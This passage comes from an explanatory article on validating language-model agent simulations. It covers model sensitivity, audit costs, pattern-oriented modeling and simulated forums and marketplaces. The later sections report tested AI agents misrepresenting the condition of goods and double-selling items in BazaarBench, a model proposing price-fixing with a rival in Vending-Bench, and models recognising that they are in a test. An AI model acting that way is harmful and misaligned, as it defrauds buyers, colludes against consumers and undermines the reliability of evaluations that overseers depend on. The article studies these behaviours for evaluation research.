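The team's verdict on whether an echo chamber existed also changed. In May it was "scope-limited", because the share of interactions within an opinion group was 46% in the least like-minded network and above 50% in the others. But 50% has no special significance when there are three opinion groups. The published scores imply that, by chance, about 37% of interactions in the least like-minded network would have stayed within a group. In October the verdict was "inconclusive", because the team had not specified what counted as an echo chamber. This was more cautious, and it shows why a study has to define an echo chamber before testing for one.

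### Comparing language models

Changing the language model is one of the most informative tests, because the same prompts can produce very different populations with different models. In *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026), the median predicted rate at which people reported symptoms ranged from about 40% to 65% across models.

If the simulation represents people, such a spread between models means that some of them are wrong, but only human data can show which. If it represents a deployed group of agents that all use one model, other models' results may be irrelevant. A claim about language-model agents in general needs evidence from several models. For example, a researcher who tested persona layout only with DeepSeek would have seen little sign of the problem that appeared in GPT-5.2 and Claude.

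### What an audit costs

The number of model calls is the number of calls per run, multiplied by the runs per condition, the conditions and the language models. These are the figures for repeating the team's tests with interacting agents:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Echo chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per run | 2 × 10 = 20 | 100 × 0.3 × 15 = 450 |
| Runs per condition | 30 | 30 |
| Conditions | 10 | 11 |
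| Language models | 4 | 4 |
| Total calls | 24,000 | 630,000 |

The echo-chamber total includes 36,000 extra calls for the condition with more active agents. Prices differ widely between models and change often. If each call uses 1,000 tokens including the reply, the first audit would cost $24 and the second $630 at $1 per million tokens, or $240 and $6,300 at $10 per million. Models that reason at length before replying could cost several times more.

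Testing combinations takes far more computation. Larooij and Törnberg note that the computation needed for sensitivity analysis grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Crossing all the echo-chamber settings would give 192 combinations and require about 14 million calls. Running models on local hardware also takes a lot of computing time. The 595 runs by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues each took between 2 and 11 hours on one GPU, for a total of roughly 1,200 to 6,500 hours.

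Researchers can save money by starting with a few runs per condition. The 75-point gap in GPT-5.2's cooperation had a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 88 points with 30 runs, so eight runs would probably have been enough to detect it. Researchers need many more runs to show that a change makes almost no difference.

Shrinking the population is riskier. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that group size affects outcomes nonlinearly and differently across models. A result that holds in an audit with 20 agents may therefore not hold with 2,000.

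### Objections to audits

Cost is one of three objections Ye and colleagues consider. They reply that exploratory work needs only a light audit and that researchers can concentrate on the changes most likely to undermine their claim. This is convincing for small simulations like theirs, where a basic audit is affordable, but less so for simulations with a million agents, where even one extra condition may be too expensive. Researchers who can't afford the audit can still make a weaker claim.

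Another objection is that every empirical method is sensitive to something. Experiments on people depend on sampling and measurement, and rule-based models depend on starting conditions. Ye and colleagues agree, but argue that other fields have developed procedures for dealing with this, such as repeating a statistical analysis under many reasonable assumptions. The objection is therefore a reason to adopt similar procedures for language-model simulations.

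Critics may also say that language models aren't people, so even a robust simulation should only suggest hypotheses. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use such simulations to evaluate platform and public-health policies, but that doesn't show they should. A better reply is that claims that survive an audit deserve more weight than those that don't, even if they are weaker than evidence from people. An audit is also useful when a simulation only suggests hypotheses. With GPT-5.2, a researcher would hypothesize that strategic players cooperate if they wrote the persona as a paragraph, but the opposite if they wrote it as a list.

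### A robust result can still be false

A simulation can pass all of these tests and still be wrong if its agents make the same error each time. If a model has learned the published outcome of an experiment, it may produce that outcome whether its persona is written as a paragraph or a table. A trained tendency to be agreeable could also keep the results the same across formats. *The PIMMUR Principles* warns that agents sharing one model can reach a consensus that reflects the model's bias instead of any social process.

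Agreement between different companies' models is stronger evidence, but those models learned from much of the same text. If four models each had an independent 20% chance of making a particular error, all four would make it only 0.16% of the time. If the error came from text they had all learned from, all four could make it close to 20% of the time.

Researchers can rule out some of these cases by also making a change that should matter. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) calls for "selective robustness", meaning that agents ignore changes in presentation but respond in the expected direction to relevant changes in the situation. An agent that always cooperates would meet only the first requirement.

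In their experiment, a hospital manager decides whether to send emergency supplies to another hospital. The payoffs are the same whether the hospitals belong to a shared regional arrangement or to separate local ones. The researchers expected more transfers under the regional arrangement. They presented both situations in four layouts and with five kinds of background information.

When the background explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two models tested, were both much more likely to transfer supplies under the regional arrangement. Sol's choices were fairly stable across layouts, but in one version of the local situation, Terra's probability of transferring supplies was 89.9% with one layout and at most 0.9% with the other three.

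The explanatory background also drew more attention to the difference between the arrangements, which may account for part of the response. An agent may also respond in the right direction but too strongly. If people were only slightly more willing to share supplies under a regional arrangement than under a local one, an agent that always shared under the first and never under the second would pass the test but still misrepresent them.

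## Does it reproduce several independent patterns at once?

Researchers still have to compare a robust result with observations, and a single match is weak evidence, as Schelling's two rules showed. Ecologists therefore began requiring models to reproduce several patterns at once. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) presented this practice as a general strategy for designing and testing agent-based models in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*.

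### How pattern-oriented modeling works

A pattern is a regularity in the target system that is unlikely to arise by chance. It can be a number, such as the share of a forum's posts that get no reply, or a tendency, such as new users leaving after a hostile reply. Modelers look for patterns at several levels, from individuals to the whole system, because a wrong rule that reproduces the patterns at one level often fails to reproduce those at another.

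The patterns first help the modeler decide what to include. If fish move to the edge of a stream during floods, the model needs water whose depth and speed vary from place to place. The modeler can leave out details that neither the patterns nor the research question requires.

Patterns also help researchers choose between theories of behavior. They program each theory as a rule, keep the rest of the model the same, and see which patterns each rule reproduces. To narrow down a model's settings, they run it with many combinations of settings and discard those that miss any pattern. In a Schelling model of a real city, for example, many combinations of threshold and vacancy rate might give the observed level of segregation, but fewer would also give the observed number of moves per year.

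Finally, as with any calibrated model, researchers check a prediction about something they did not use in any earlier step.

### Three rules for a trout

Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, used patterns to compare three rules for how trout choose where to feed. They simulated a 184-meter stretch of a California creek, divided into cells that differed in depth, water speed and food. Each day, every fish moved to the best cell within reach, and larger fish ate first. Under one rule, the best cell was the one with the fastest growth that day. Under another, it was the one with the best chance of surviving that day's dangers, leaving aside starvation. The third rule looked 90 days ahead and maximized "expected maturity", which is the product of three quantities:

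expected maturity = S × F × R

S is the chance of surviving predators and other dangers for 90 days, F is the chance of not starving in that time, and R is the fraction of adult size that the fish will have reached.

Suppose an adult trout, for which R is already 1, can choose between a cell where it has a 99.8% chance of surviving each day's dangers and one where the chance is 99.6%. Over 90 days, S is 0.998<sup>90</sup> ≈ 0.84 in the first cell and 0.996<sup>90</sup> ≈ 0.70 in the second. The riskier cell is better only if its extra food raises F by more than about 20%, which can happen when food is scarce but not when it is plentiful everywhere. In one simulation with five adult trout, Railsback and Harvey cut the food supply by two-thirds, and four of the fish immediately moved from cells with daily survival above 99.8% to one with 99.6%.

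The researchers took six patterns from studies of real fish and stated in advance what would count as reproducing each one.

| Pattern in real trout | Maximize growth | Maximize survival | Maximize expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest fish takes the best feeding spot, and the next largest replaces it when it is gone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish move to the stream's edges in a flood and return afterward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
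| Young fish use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young fish move to shallower, faster water when predatory fish are present | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Adults accept more danger when food becomes scarce | No | No | Yes |

A researcher who tested only the response to floods would have accepted all three rules. The failures also help explain what two of the rules lack. When food falls by the same proportion everywhere, the same cell still offers the fastest growth, so a fish that maximizes today's growth has no reason to move. A fish has a reason to move if it considers the risk of starving over the next three months.

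The tests were fairly lenient, because Railsback and Harvey set no numerical tolerances. When predators were present, the young fish that maximized expected maturity moved from an average depth of 35 cm to 27 cm, but the speed of the water they used hardly changed. The researchers still counted this as a success, explaining that the simulated creek had slow shallow water, whereas most shallow water in a comparable experiment on real trout was fast. This explanation is plausible, but they could have tested it by simulating a stream without slow shallows.

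Railsback, Harvey and colleagues (2002) then tested the model against patterns in whole populations in *Population-level analysis and validation of an individual-based cutthroat trout model*. The model reproduced several patterns, but not the differences in variability between age groups seen in the field. They suggested that this might be because the sites differed, because deaths from predators were more random than the model assumed, or because the field study had estimated the fishes' ages badly. A mismatch may therefore come from the data instead of the model.

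### The acceptance rule

The rule for accepting a model can be written formally. Let O<sub>i</sub> be the observed value of pattern i, S<sub>i</sub> the simulated value, d<sub>i</sub> a measure of the distance between them, and ε<sub>i</sub> the largest distance the researcher will tolerate. With k patterns, the researcher accepts the model only if

d<sub>i</sub>(S<sub>i</sub>, O<sub>i</sub>) < ε<sub>i</sub> for every i from 1 to k.

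An average score is less strict because it can hide a failure on one pattern. Suppose a researcher scales four distances so that each tolerance is 1, and the results are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.5. The average is 0.7, which is below 1, even though the model failed on the fourth pattern.

Testing a model against several weak patterns can rule out more wrong models than testing it against one strong pattern. Suppose 5% of wrong models would match the strong pattern, while 40% would match any given one of five weak patterns. If these matches are independent, only 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%, of wrong models would match all five weak patterns. Researchers will also reject more good models, because a good model with a 95% chance of matching each of five independent patterns has a 77% chance of matching them all.

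Leakage breaks the independence condition because a language model's training data may describe every published pattern in a researcher's set. Simulated trout that follow coded rules don't have this problem. Suppose researchers test five patterns, and 20% of wrong simulations match all of them because the agents reproduce what the literature describes. Each of the other wrong simulations has a 25% chance of matching any given pattern, independently of the rest. The overall match rate for each pattern is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%, so researchers who look at the patterns one at a time will see nothing unusual. But about 20% of wrong simulations match all five, compared with about 1% if the matches were independent at the same 40% rate.

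| Test | Wrong models that pass | Good models that pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong pattern | 5% | 95% | 19 |
| Five weak patterns, independent | 1% | 77% | 76 |
| Five weak patterns, with leakage | 20% | 77% | 4 |

The ratio measures how strongly a pass supports a good model over a wrong one. With leakage, five patterns are a weaker test than the single strong one, and at least 20% of wrong models would still pass no matter how many published patterns were added.

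The 20% is only an illustration. The true share could be much lower, since language models acting as agents often fail to produce results that they can forecast. Researchers can reduce the problem by including a pattern from data that the model can't have been trained on, such as unpublished platform records or data on events after the training cutoff. Testing exact quantities also helps, because a model has probably learned that a few users write most of a forum's posts, but not what share they wrote on a particular small forum last month.

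Patterns can also overlap without leakage. The two simpler trout rules failed the last two tests for the same reason, so those tests were not really independent. To measure overlap, researchers can build deliberately wrong versions of their simulation, for instance with shuffled personas or agents that act at random, and count how many match both patterns. If 20 of 50 wrong versions match one pattern and 20 match another, about eight should match both by chance. If 18 match both, the second pattern adds little to the first.

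### Matching the path as well as the end

A simulation can also reach the right final state through the wrong process, which *SLALOM* (Lee and Seering, 2026) calls the "stopped clock" problem. For example, a simulated policy might reduce toxic posts by 20% because users talk more calmly, or because a minority stops posting. *SLALOM* proposes extending pattern-oriented modeling to measurements over time.

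The method's example uses recordings of 15 four-person teams, each designing a product over four meetings. Each team's time is divided into 100 intervals to measure how unequally members shared the talking, how varied the content was, and how closely members matched one another's style of speech. Inequality in talking, where 0 means everyone talks equally, averaged about 0.48 a quarter of the way through, 0.37 just before the middle and 0.32 at the 70% mark. A simulation has to pass through a series of "gates", each spanning two standard deviations either side of the human average at one stage.

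Simulated teams may work faster or slower than real ones, so Lee and Seering compare the series using dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses time to find the alignment with the smallest total distance. If the human series is 1, 3, 2, a simulation that follows the same path at half speed (1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2) has a distance of 0. A simulation that stays at 2 ends at the right value but has a distance of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

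Lee and Seering tested the method on three invented series. A realistic one scored 0.049, one that barely changed scored 0.096, and one in which a single speaker took over scored 0.480. The method ranked the series as intended, but this doesn't show that it would find faults in an actual simulation.

The gates may also be too strict in combination. Checking all three measures at four stages creates 12 gates. If about 95% of real teams pass each gate and the results are independent, only 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 54%, of real teams would pass them all. The final score can be too lenient because it adds up the distances, so a good match on one measure can make up for a bad one on another. Time warping also ignores some errors in speed, so it is unsuitable on its own for studying how quickly a rumor spreads. Lee and Seering acknowledge that their method needs detailed records over time, which are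 scarce, and that it can't handle processes that loop or branch.

### Choosing between agent designs

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) compared designs of language-model agents much as Railsback and Harvey compared rules for trout. All the agents used GPT-4o. Before each decision, the model answered preparatory questions, and the program added its answers to the prompt. The designs differed in whether these questions covered the agent's personality, the other players' likely thinking (its "theory of mind"), the best strategy for earning money, or the agent's emotions. The researchers began with the simplest design and added parts when it failed to reproduce human results.

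In the first experiment, an agent watched a player keep $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to punish that player by taking away $6. A newcomer then decided how much money to entrust to the watcher. The amount tripled, and the watcher chose how much to give back. In the original experiment, people entrusted more to watchers who had punished, and those watchers did return more.

Agents without personas always punished, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. With personas, some agents didn't punish, and the punishers returned more money than they did. But newcomers trusted both groups about equally, sending 48.5% of their money to punishers and 48.0% to non-punishers. When the researchers added the question about other players' thinking, the figures became 50.0% and 41.0%, compared with 61.9% and 45.5% for people.

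In the second experiment, groups of four repeatedly decided how much of a 10-point allowance to put into a shared fund, which doubled and was then split equally. In one condition, players could send notes about a group member to that person's future partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone from a round. The human data showed six patterns: three differences between conditions and three trends over the rounds.

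The design from the punishment experiment reproduced three of the six patterns. Adding the strategy question raised this to five. The remaining error was in the gossip condition, where people's contributions fell over time and the agents' stayed flat. The question about emotions did not help. This table shows average contributions over six rounds, out of 60 points, for people and for agents with the strategy question. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

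| Condition | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 17.5 (16.3) | 12.5 (6.5) |
| Gossip | 29.8 (16.5) | 30.4 (4.3) |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 (14.8) | 35.8 (6.6) |

Cross and colleagues counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in people. A rule that also set tolerances for the size of the effect and the variation in responses would have been much harder to satisfy. The option to exclude players added 13.1 points to people's contributions but 5.4 to the agents', and people's contributions varied two to four times as much as the agents'.

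The strategy question also steered the agents by telling them to focus on "selfishly maximizing" their earnings and asking whether they should become more or less cooperative as the rounds progressed, given their condition. Changes in cooperation over the rounds were among the patterns the agents were supposed to reproduce. GPT-4o may also have learned about the results of the human studies in training, since those studies date from 2014 and 2016.

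Predictions about new conditions are therefore more informative than the matches. As watchers, 64.8% of agents punished when the newcomer would learn their choice, but only 48.9% did when it was private. Cross and colleagues attribute the difference to concern for reputation and the private punishment to moral motives. The second conclusion is doubtful because GPT-4o punished every time without a persona, so the private punishment may just reflect the model's tendency to punish.

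Cross and colleagues also predicted that a discussion before each round would increase contributions. With discussion, the agents' average rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points, still below the 42.9 that people contributed without it, so the predicted direction is more credible than the predicted amount. The researchers had not yet tested either prediction on people. Earlier research had already suggested that people behave more generously when others are watching, so some fall in private punishment would be unsurprising, and its size would be the better test.

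### Comparisons with social-media data

Social-media platforms keep detailed records, so researchers can compare a simulation with many patterns at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OASIS*, a platform that can simulate up to a million users, and compared its results with 198 real cases of a post spreading on X. The simulation roughly matched how many users took part and the largest number of users at any one step in the chain of reposts. But the simulated chains were too short, and the average error across the measures was about 30%.

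This mismatch matters for a study of rumors because a post can reach 500 people who all see the original, or 500 people who pass it on to one another, and moderators would need different measures in each case. Yang and colleagues think the mismatch came from their simplified recommendation system and a lack of detail in users' profiles.

They also repeated a field experiment on herding, the tendency to follow other people's choices. The program gave some new comments on a simulated Reddit an initial like, some an initial dislike and others neither. Comments that started with a like ended with scores close to those in the human data. After an initial dislike, agents tended to add more dislikes or give fewer likes, while people were more likely to push the score back up. The agents therefore herded more strongly than people only after a dislike, which a single average for "social influence"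 could have hidden.

*The PIMMUR Principles* argues that showing agents the majority's choice reveals an experiment's purpose. That objection is weaker here because real Reddit users can also see a comment's score. But the agents all used Llama 3 8B, a small model, and a larger one might herd less.

A simulation can also have the right number of users without reproducing their conversations. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared repeated runs of a simulated technology forum with data from Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The simulation matched the number of new threads, the number of users and the size of the largest connected group. It did not match the number of comments, the average thread length or most network measures. It also produced too much toxicity overall, and in the wrong parts of the discussion. The researchers had prompted some personas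 to be toxic, so they did not claim that toxicity emerged by itself.

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three small models could predict individual users' comments from their earlier comments and a short biography. Extra training on other users' comments brought the English predictions closer to the real comments in both length and meaning. In Luxembourgish, it improved only the length, so a study that checked length alone would have reported a large improvement. For one model, Qwen3, the predicted comments went from 2.4 times the real length to 0.9 times, but their distance in meaning from the real comments rose from 0.578 to 0.610, on a scale from 0 to 2.

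Even a single concept, such as polarization, may need to be checked against two patterns. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports 991 simulations of societies with 100 agents. When agents' personalities were more varied, their opinions were more spread out but less divided into separate camps. In societies of similar agents, the agents tended to agree with one another inside echo chambers. A researcher could therefore conclude that varied personalities increase polarization or reduce it, depending on the measure.

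### Checking the response to an intervention

Simulations that inform platform policy have to predict the effects of changes. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested ways to increase engagement with reliable news. Their 13,835 agents used GPT-4o-mini and saw a new feed of 40 posts at each of 20 steps. For some agents, the program replaced two or four posts with news.

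The researchers compared the effect with the result of a field experiment on YouTube. There, raising the share of news in people's recommendations by 12.0 percentage points raised the share of news in the videos they watched by 16.3 points, a ratio of 1.36. In the simulation, the ratio was 1.33 with two news posts and 1.11 with four.

Agents that chose posts at random would have a ratio of about 1, because news would make up the same share of their choices as of their feeds. Despite the apparent close agreement, the result with four posts is closer to random choice than to the human figure. Li and colleagues also point out that the studies covered different platforms and behavior, with video watching measured in one and likes, comments, reposts and follows in the other.

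Moving two news posts near the top of the feed had a much larger effect. Agents engaged with news 1.62 times per step, compared with 0.23 when the same posts appeared at random positions. However, agents in the control group gave 70% of their engagement to the first three posts, whether or not those were news. People also favor the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while a language model receives the whole feed as one prompt and may respond to a post's position in the text. Li and colleagues recommend separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. Until someone does this, the comparison with YouTube supports at most their results on adding news, not those on moving it.

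### A pattern set for a simulated forum

Suppose researchers want to know whether a forum should hide comments' scores for the first hour to reduce herding. They could require their simulation to match four kinds of pattern before using it to predict the effect.

| Kind of pattern | What to compare with the real forum | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between individuals | How much users differ in commenting and voting, and how steady each user's habits are from week to week | Agents that are near-copies, or that differ only through random sampling |
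| Network | How deep threads go, who replies to whom, and how often replies cross opinion groups | Agents that answer the original post and ignore each other, or that avoid disagreement |
| Timing | How votes and replies build up during a comment's first day | A wrong order of turns, or a correct final score that agents reached too quickly |
| Response to an intervention | How an initial like or dislike, assigned at random, changes the final score | Herding that is stronger than in people |

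The first comparison should include users who never post. Li and colleagues excluded 1,165 of their 15,000 agents because they took no action at any step, but on a real forum silent readers are part of the variation between people. For the third comparison, the researchers have to decide in advance how many simulated steps make up an hour. Otherwise, they could adjust the number until the curves match.

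To set tolerances for the first three kinds of pattern, they could measure how much the forum varies between ordinary weeks. They might compare many pairs of these weeks and choose the distance that 95% of the pairs stay within. For the intervention, the tolerance could depend on the uncertainty in the human experiment and on how large an error would change the decision about hiding scores.

The researchers should also hold back one result while they design the simulation, ideally from a small, unpublished trial in which the forum hid scores for some comments. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends testing how a proposed mechanism responds to an intervention, checking that the response holds across models and wordings, and looking for the proposed sequence of events in the agents' logs. If agents downvote comments because they see a low score, hiding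 the score should reduce the downvotes, and the logs should show that agents usually saw the low score before they voted.

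## What changes when the simulation is meant to test AI?

If a forum's real users will be AI agents rather than people, the model under test is part of the target system. Strong herding may then be a finding rather than an error. Knowledge of game theory was likewise a finding when the naming game was used to study AI populations.

A simulation meant to test AI agents can still misrepresent its target. The deployed agent may have a different model version, prompt or set of tools from the tested one. The agent's simulated surroundings may also differ from the real ones, including its customers, its trading partners, the platform's rules and the penalties for cheating. For example, the tested agent's politeness may be a finding, but simulated customers who are more polite than real ones are an error in the simulation. *The PIMMUR Principles*, the audit of 576 studies, calls for human data only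 when researchers claim that their agents resemble people, but a test of AI agents also needs outside data on deployed agents and the people they deal with.

### A market where agents take the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches, questions businesses, receives proposals and pays for one.

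The researchers score a purchase as V × F − P. V is what the order is worth to the customer, which they set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer wanted and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. If a meal usually costs $11, a complete order for $10 scores 22 − 10 = 12, while an $8 order at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted scores −8.

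Because the researchers know every menu and price, they can calculate the best possible purchases. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this optimum when the program gave them the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered customers' total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

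Agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast businesses, although the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). They warn that businesses would compete on speed instead of quality, and they consider it essential to simulate the whole market when testing agents and market designs.

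The validation consists of five runs per experiment, two kinds of business, several models and the calculated optimum, with no data from a working market. It supports the claim that these models take the first offer in this software, but a real platform might collect offers for a minute and show them together. That could remove much of the bias, since the strongest models showed little preference for position when they chose from a list of search results. However, the businesses in that list were identical, so a customer would lose nothing by taking the first. A test in which later offers are cheaper would measure how much more customers pay by taking the first one.

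### A resale market with records of who owns what

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where agents buy and sell second-hand goods for their users. They first ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, using one language model per market and goods from a sample of eBay listings. They then copied each market, switched 20 of its agents to the model being tested, and ran the copy for another seven days. In each run, the 20 agents all received ordinary instructions, ordinary instructions with added sales targets and deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. Testing five models in three markets under three sets of instructions took 45 runs.

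The program records each item's owner and condition, so the researchers can check a seller's claims without relying on a judge. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the sellers were ordered to exploit others, the figure was 33.4%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Deadlines led to more attempts to promise one item to several buyers (107, up from 71), although nobody had told the agents to break the rules.

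Wang and colleagues state that these are measurements of simulated markets, not estimates of fraud on a live platform. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) presents simulation as a practical way to measure agents in real-world marketplaces. That claim would require evidence from those marketplaces.

A flaw in BazaarBench's inspection tool shows why the more cautious claim is right. Buyers could inspect an item before confirming a purchase in person, but the tool only returned a quality value stored with the listing. If the seller did not have the item, the program had drawn that value at random from the advertised range. A buyer could therefore inspect a phone that did not exist and be told it was in good condition. Of 16,396 inspections, 16,357 returned a value in the advertised range. In the runs with orders to exploit others, the tool showed a worse condition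 than advertised in 38 deals, and buyers cancelled 31 of them.

The share of bad deals that went through therefore partly measures the tool. The sellers' attempts are better evidence about the models, because a seller writes a listing before anyone inspects the item. GPT-5.4 tried to overstate an item's condition in 2 listings under ordinary instructions and in 677 when instructed to exploit others. Easy sales may have encouraged some of the later attempts, but they can't explain most of a difference that large.

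The tool also affects whether cheating is profitable. The tested agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 under orders to exploit others. When the researchers assumed that inspection would expose a bad item and the buyer would refuse it, the averages fell to $17.65 and $18.18. To know whether fraud would be profitable for real agents, researchers first have to find out how well real buyers inspect items.

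Wang and colleagues compared instructions by starting runs from the same saved day, and they released the saved markets so others can repeat the runs or add models. But they ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once. Their confidence intervals come from resampling agents, and agents that trade in the same market are not independent observations.

### Language models as companies and regulators

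*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates institutions. Language models play six AI companies, a regulator and four kinds of funder over 40 monthly rounds, while consumers and the media follow coded rules. The subject is AI, but the target system consists of human organizations, so it is again an error if the model playing a company's strategy team is more cautious than a real team. Dave and colleagues based the actors' incentives on documented ones but did not check whether practitioners recognize themselves in the portrayal.

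One study tested whether keeping a benchmark's questions and scoring weights private brings its scores closer to users' satisfaction. Making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on ten and widened it on three, including one for clinical reasoning.

A change in weights can produce this result without any change in the AI systems. Suppose a company's system has abilities of 0.7 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. It would score 0.57 on a medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. If the private version shifts ten percentage points of weight from knowledge to reasoning, the score rises to 0.59, so a benchmark that already overstated the system's performance would overstate it further. In the simulation, companies had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it.

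Nobody can observe the same industry with every benchmark public and then with every benchmark private. Dave and colleagues therefore followed Sargent's scheme for unobservable systems, exploring the model's behavior and comparing the model with others. They required it to get only the direction and order of effects right, and treated the sizes of those effects as products of its settings.

Their statistics follow Averill Law's framework for "terminating" simulations, which have a definite end. Each complete run counts as one observation, because the rounds within a run depend on one another. The researchers also gave paired conditions the same random seeds, so that both have the same early accidents and scandals. This makes differences easier to detect, since

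Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

If the results of two conditions each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3, the difference between them has a variance of 2, compared with 8 for unrelated runs. Using the same seed for both conditions helps less with language models, because the seed doesn't control how the provider's servers sample replies.

In place of real data, the team offers several checks of whether the result is coherent.

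| Check | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coded decisions | Replaced the language models with simple rules | Same direction on 12 of 13 benchmarks |
| Other language models | Repeated the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, three runs per condition | Same order of conditions |
| Private reporting alone | Kept the public weights but reported scores as for private benchmarks | Each gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, close to chance |
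| Rescoring | Applied public and private weights to the same final abilities | Correct direction on all 13 benchmarks |
| Prediction from the start | Fitted a statistical model to the starting conditions | Explained 97.4% of the variation, against 97.6% using abilities from the full run |

These checks are good evidence that the change in weights causes the result inside the program, but weak evidence about the industry, because every version uses the same scoring system with weights that the researchers set by hand. If those weights are wrong, every version will give the same wrong answer.

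The checks also suggest that this result didn't need language models. Dave and colleagues point out that the companies' development during the run matters, because applying the weights to their starting abilities gives the wrong direction on three benchmarks. But the coded companies developed in much the same way as the language-model ones. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and don't claim to predict a real market, which fits the evidence. An outside test could score the same AI systems on the public and private versions of real benchmarks and see which scores rise.

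### How simulated users differ from people

In both marketplaces, each user is just a request or a persona and never speaks during a run. Many other tests of AI agents use a language model to play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) said that direct comparisons between simulated and human users were scarce. Two studies have since made such comparisons with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests.

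Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. A developer who relied on the models that produced that rate would expect the agent to fail about 22% of the time, but it failed about 36% of the time with people.

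The simulated customers made the agent's work easier by giving all the details at once and staying patient when it made mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Using a more capable model didn't reliably help. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect their findings about people. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

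The benchmark's definition of success is also doubtful. It checks whether the final database matches the expected one, yet people rated 70.6% of the conversations failing this check as successful. They may have been too generous, since a customer can't see every error in a database, but they also rated a third of the passing conversations as failures or only partial successes.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Success ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes in five simulated attempts, from zero to five. The simulated success rate therefore averaged 50%, compared with 45.2% with participants in the United States.

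This small difference combines larger errors in opposite directions. Tasks that had always failed with a simulated customer succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of these errors would appear even with perfect simulated customers. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks were in the always-failed group by chance.

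All the groups drew from the same 18 tasks, so luck in choosing tasks can't explain the differences between them. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Testing with a single simulated customer would therefore hide a problem that mainly affects some users.

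Researchers don't have to repeat every test with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### When the model suspects a test

An agent that recognizes an experiment can spoil a study of human society. In a test of AI, recognition matters if the model would act differently with real money or real customers. Shared-resource games are among the easiest to recognize. Under the audit's rule, 10.5% of studies of public goods and common resources kept their purpose hidden from the models, compared with 36.7% of market studies and 52.2% of negotiation studies.

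Vending-Bench provides evidence on how this affects behavior. In it, the AI testing company Andon Labs has models run simulated vending-machine businesses, and in one version several models compete and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that a Claude model that had agreed with a rival to sell water at $3 also indicated that it knew it was in a simulation.

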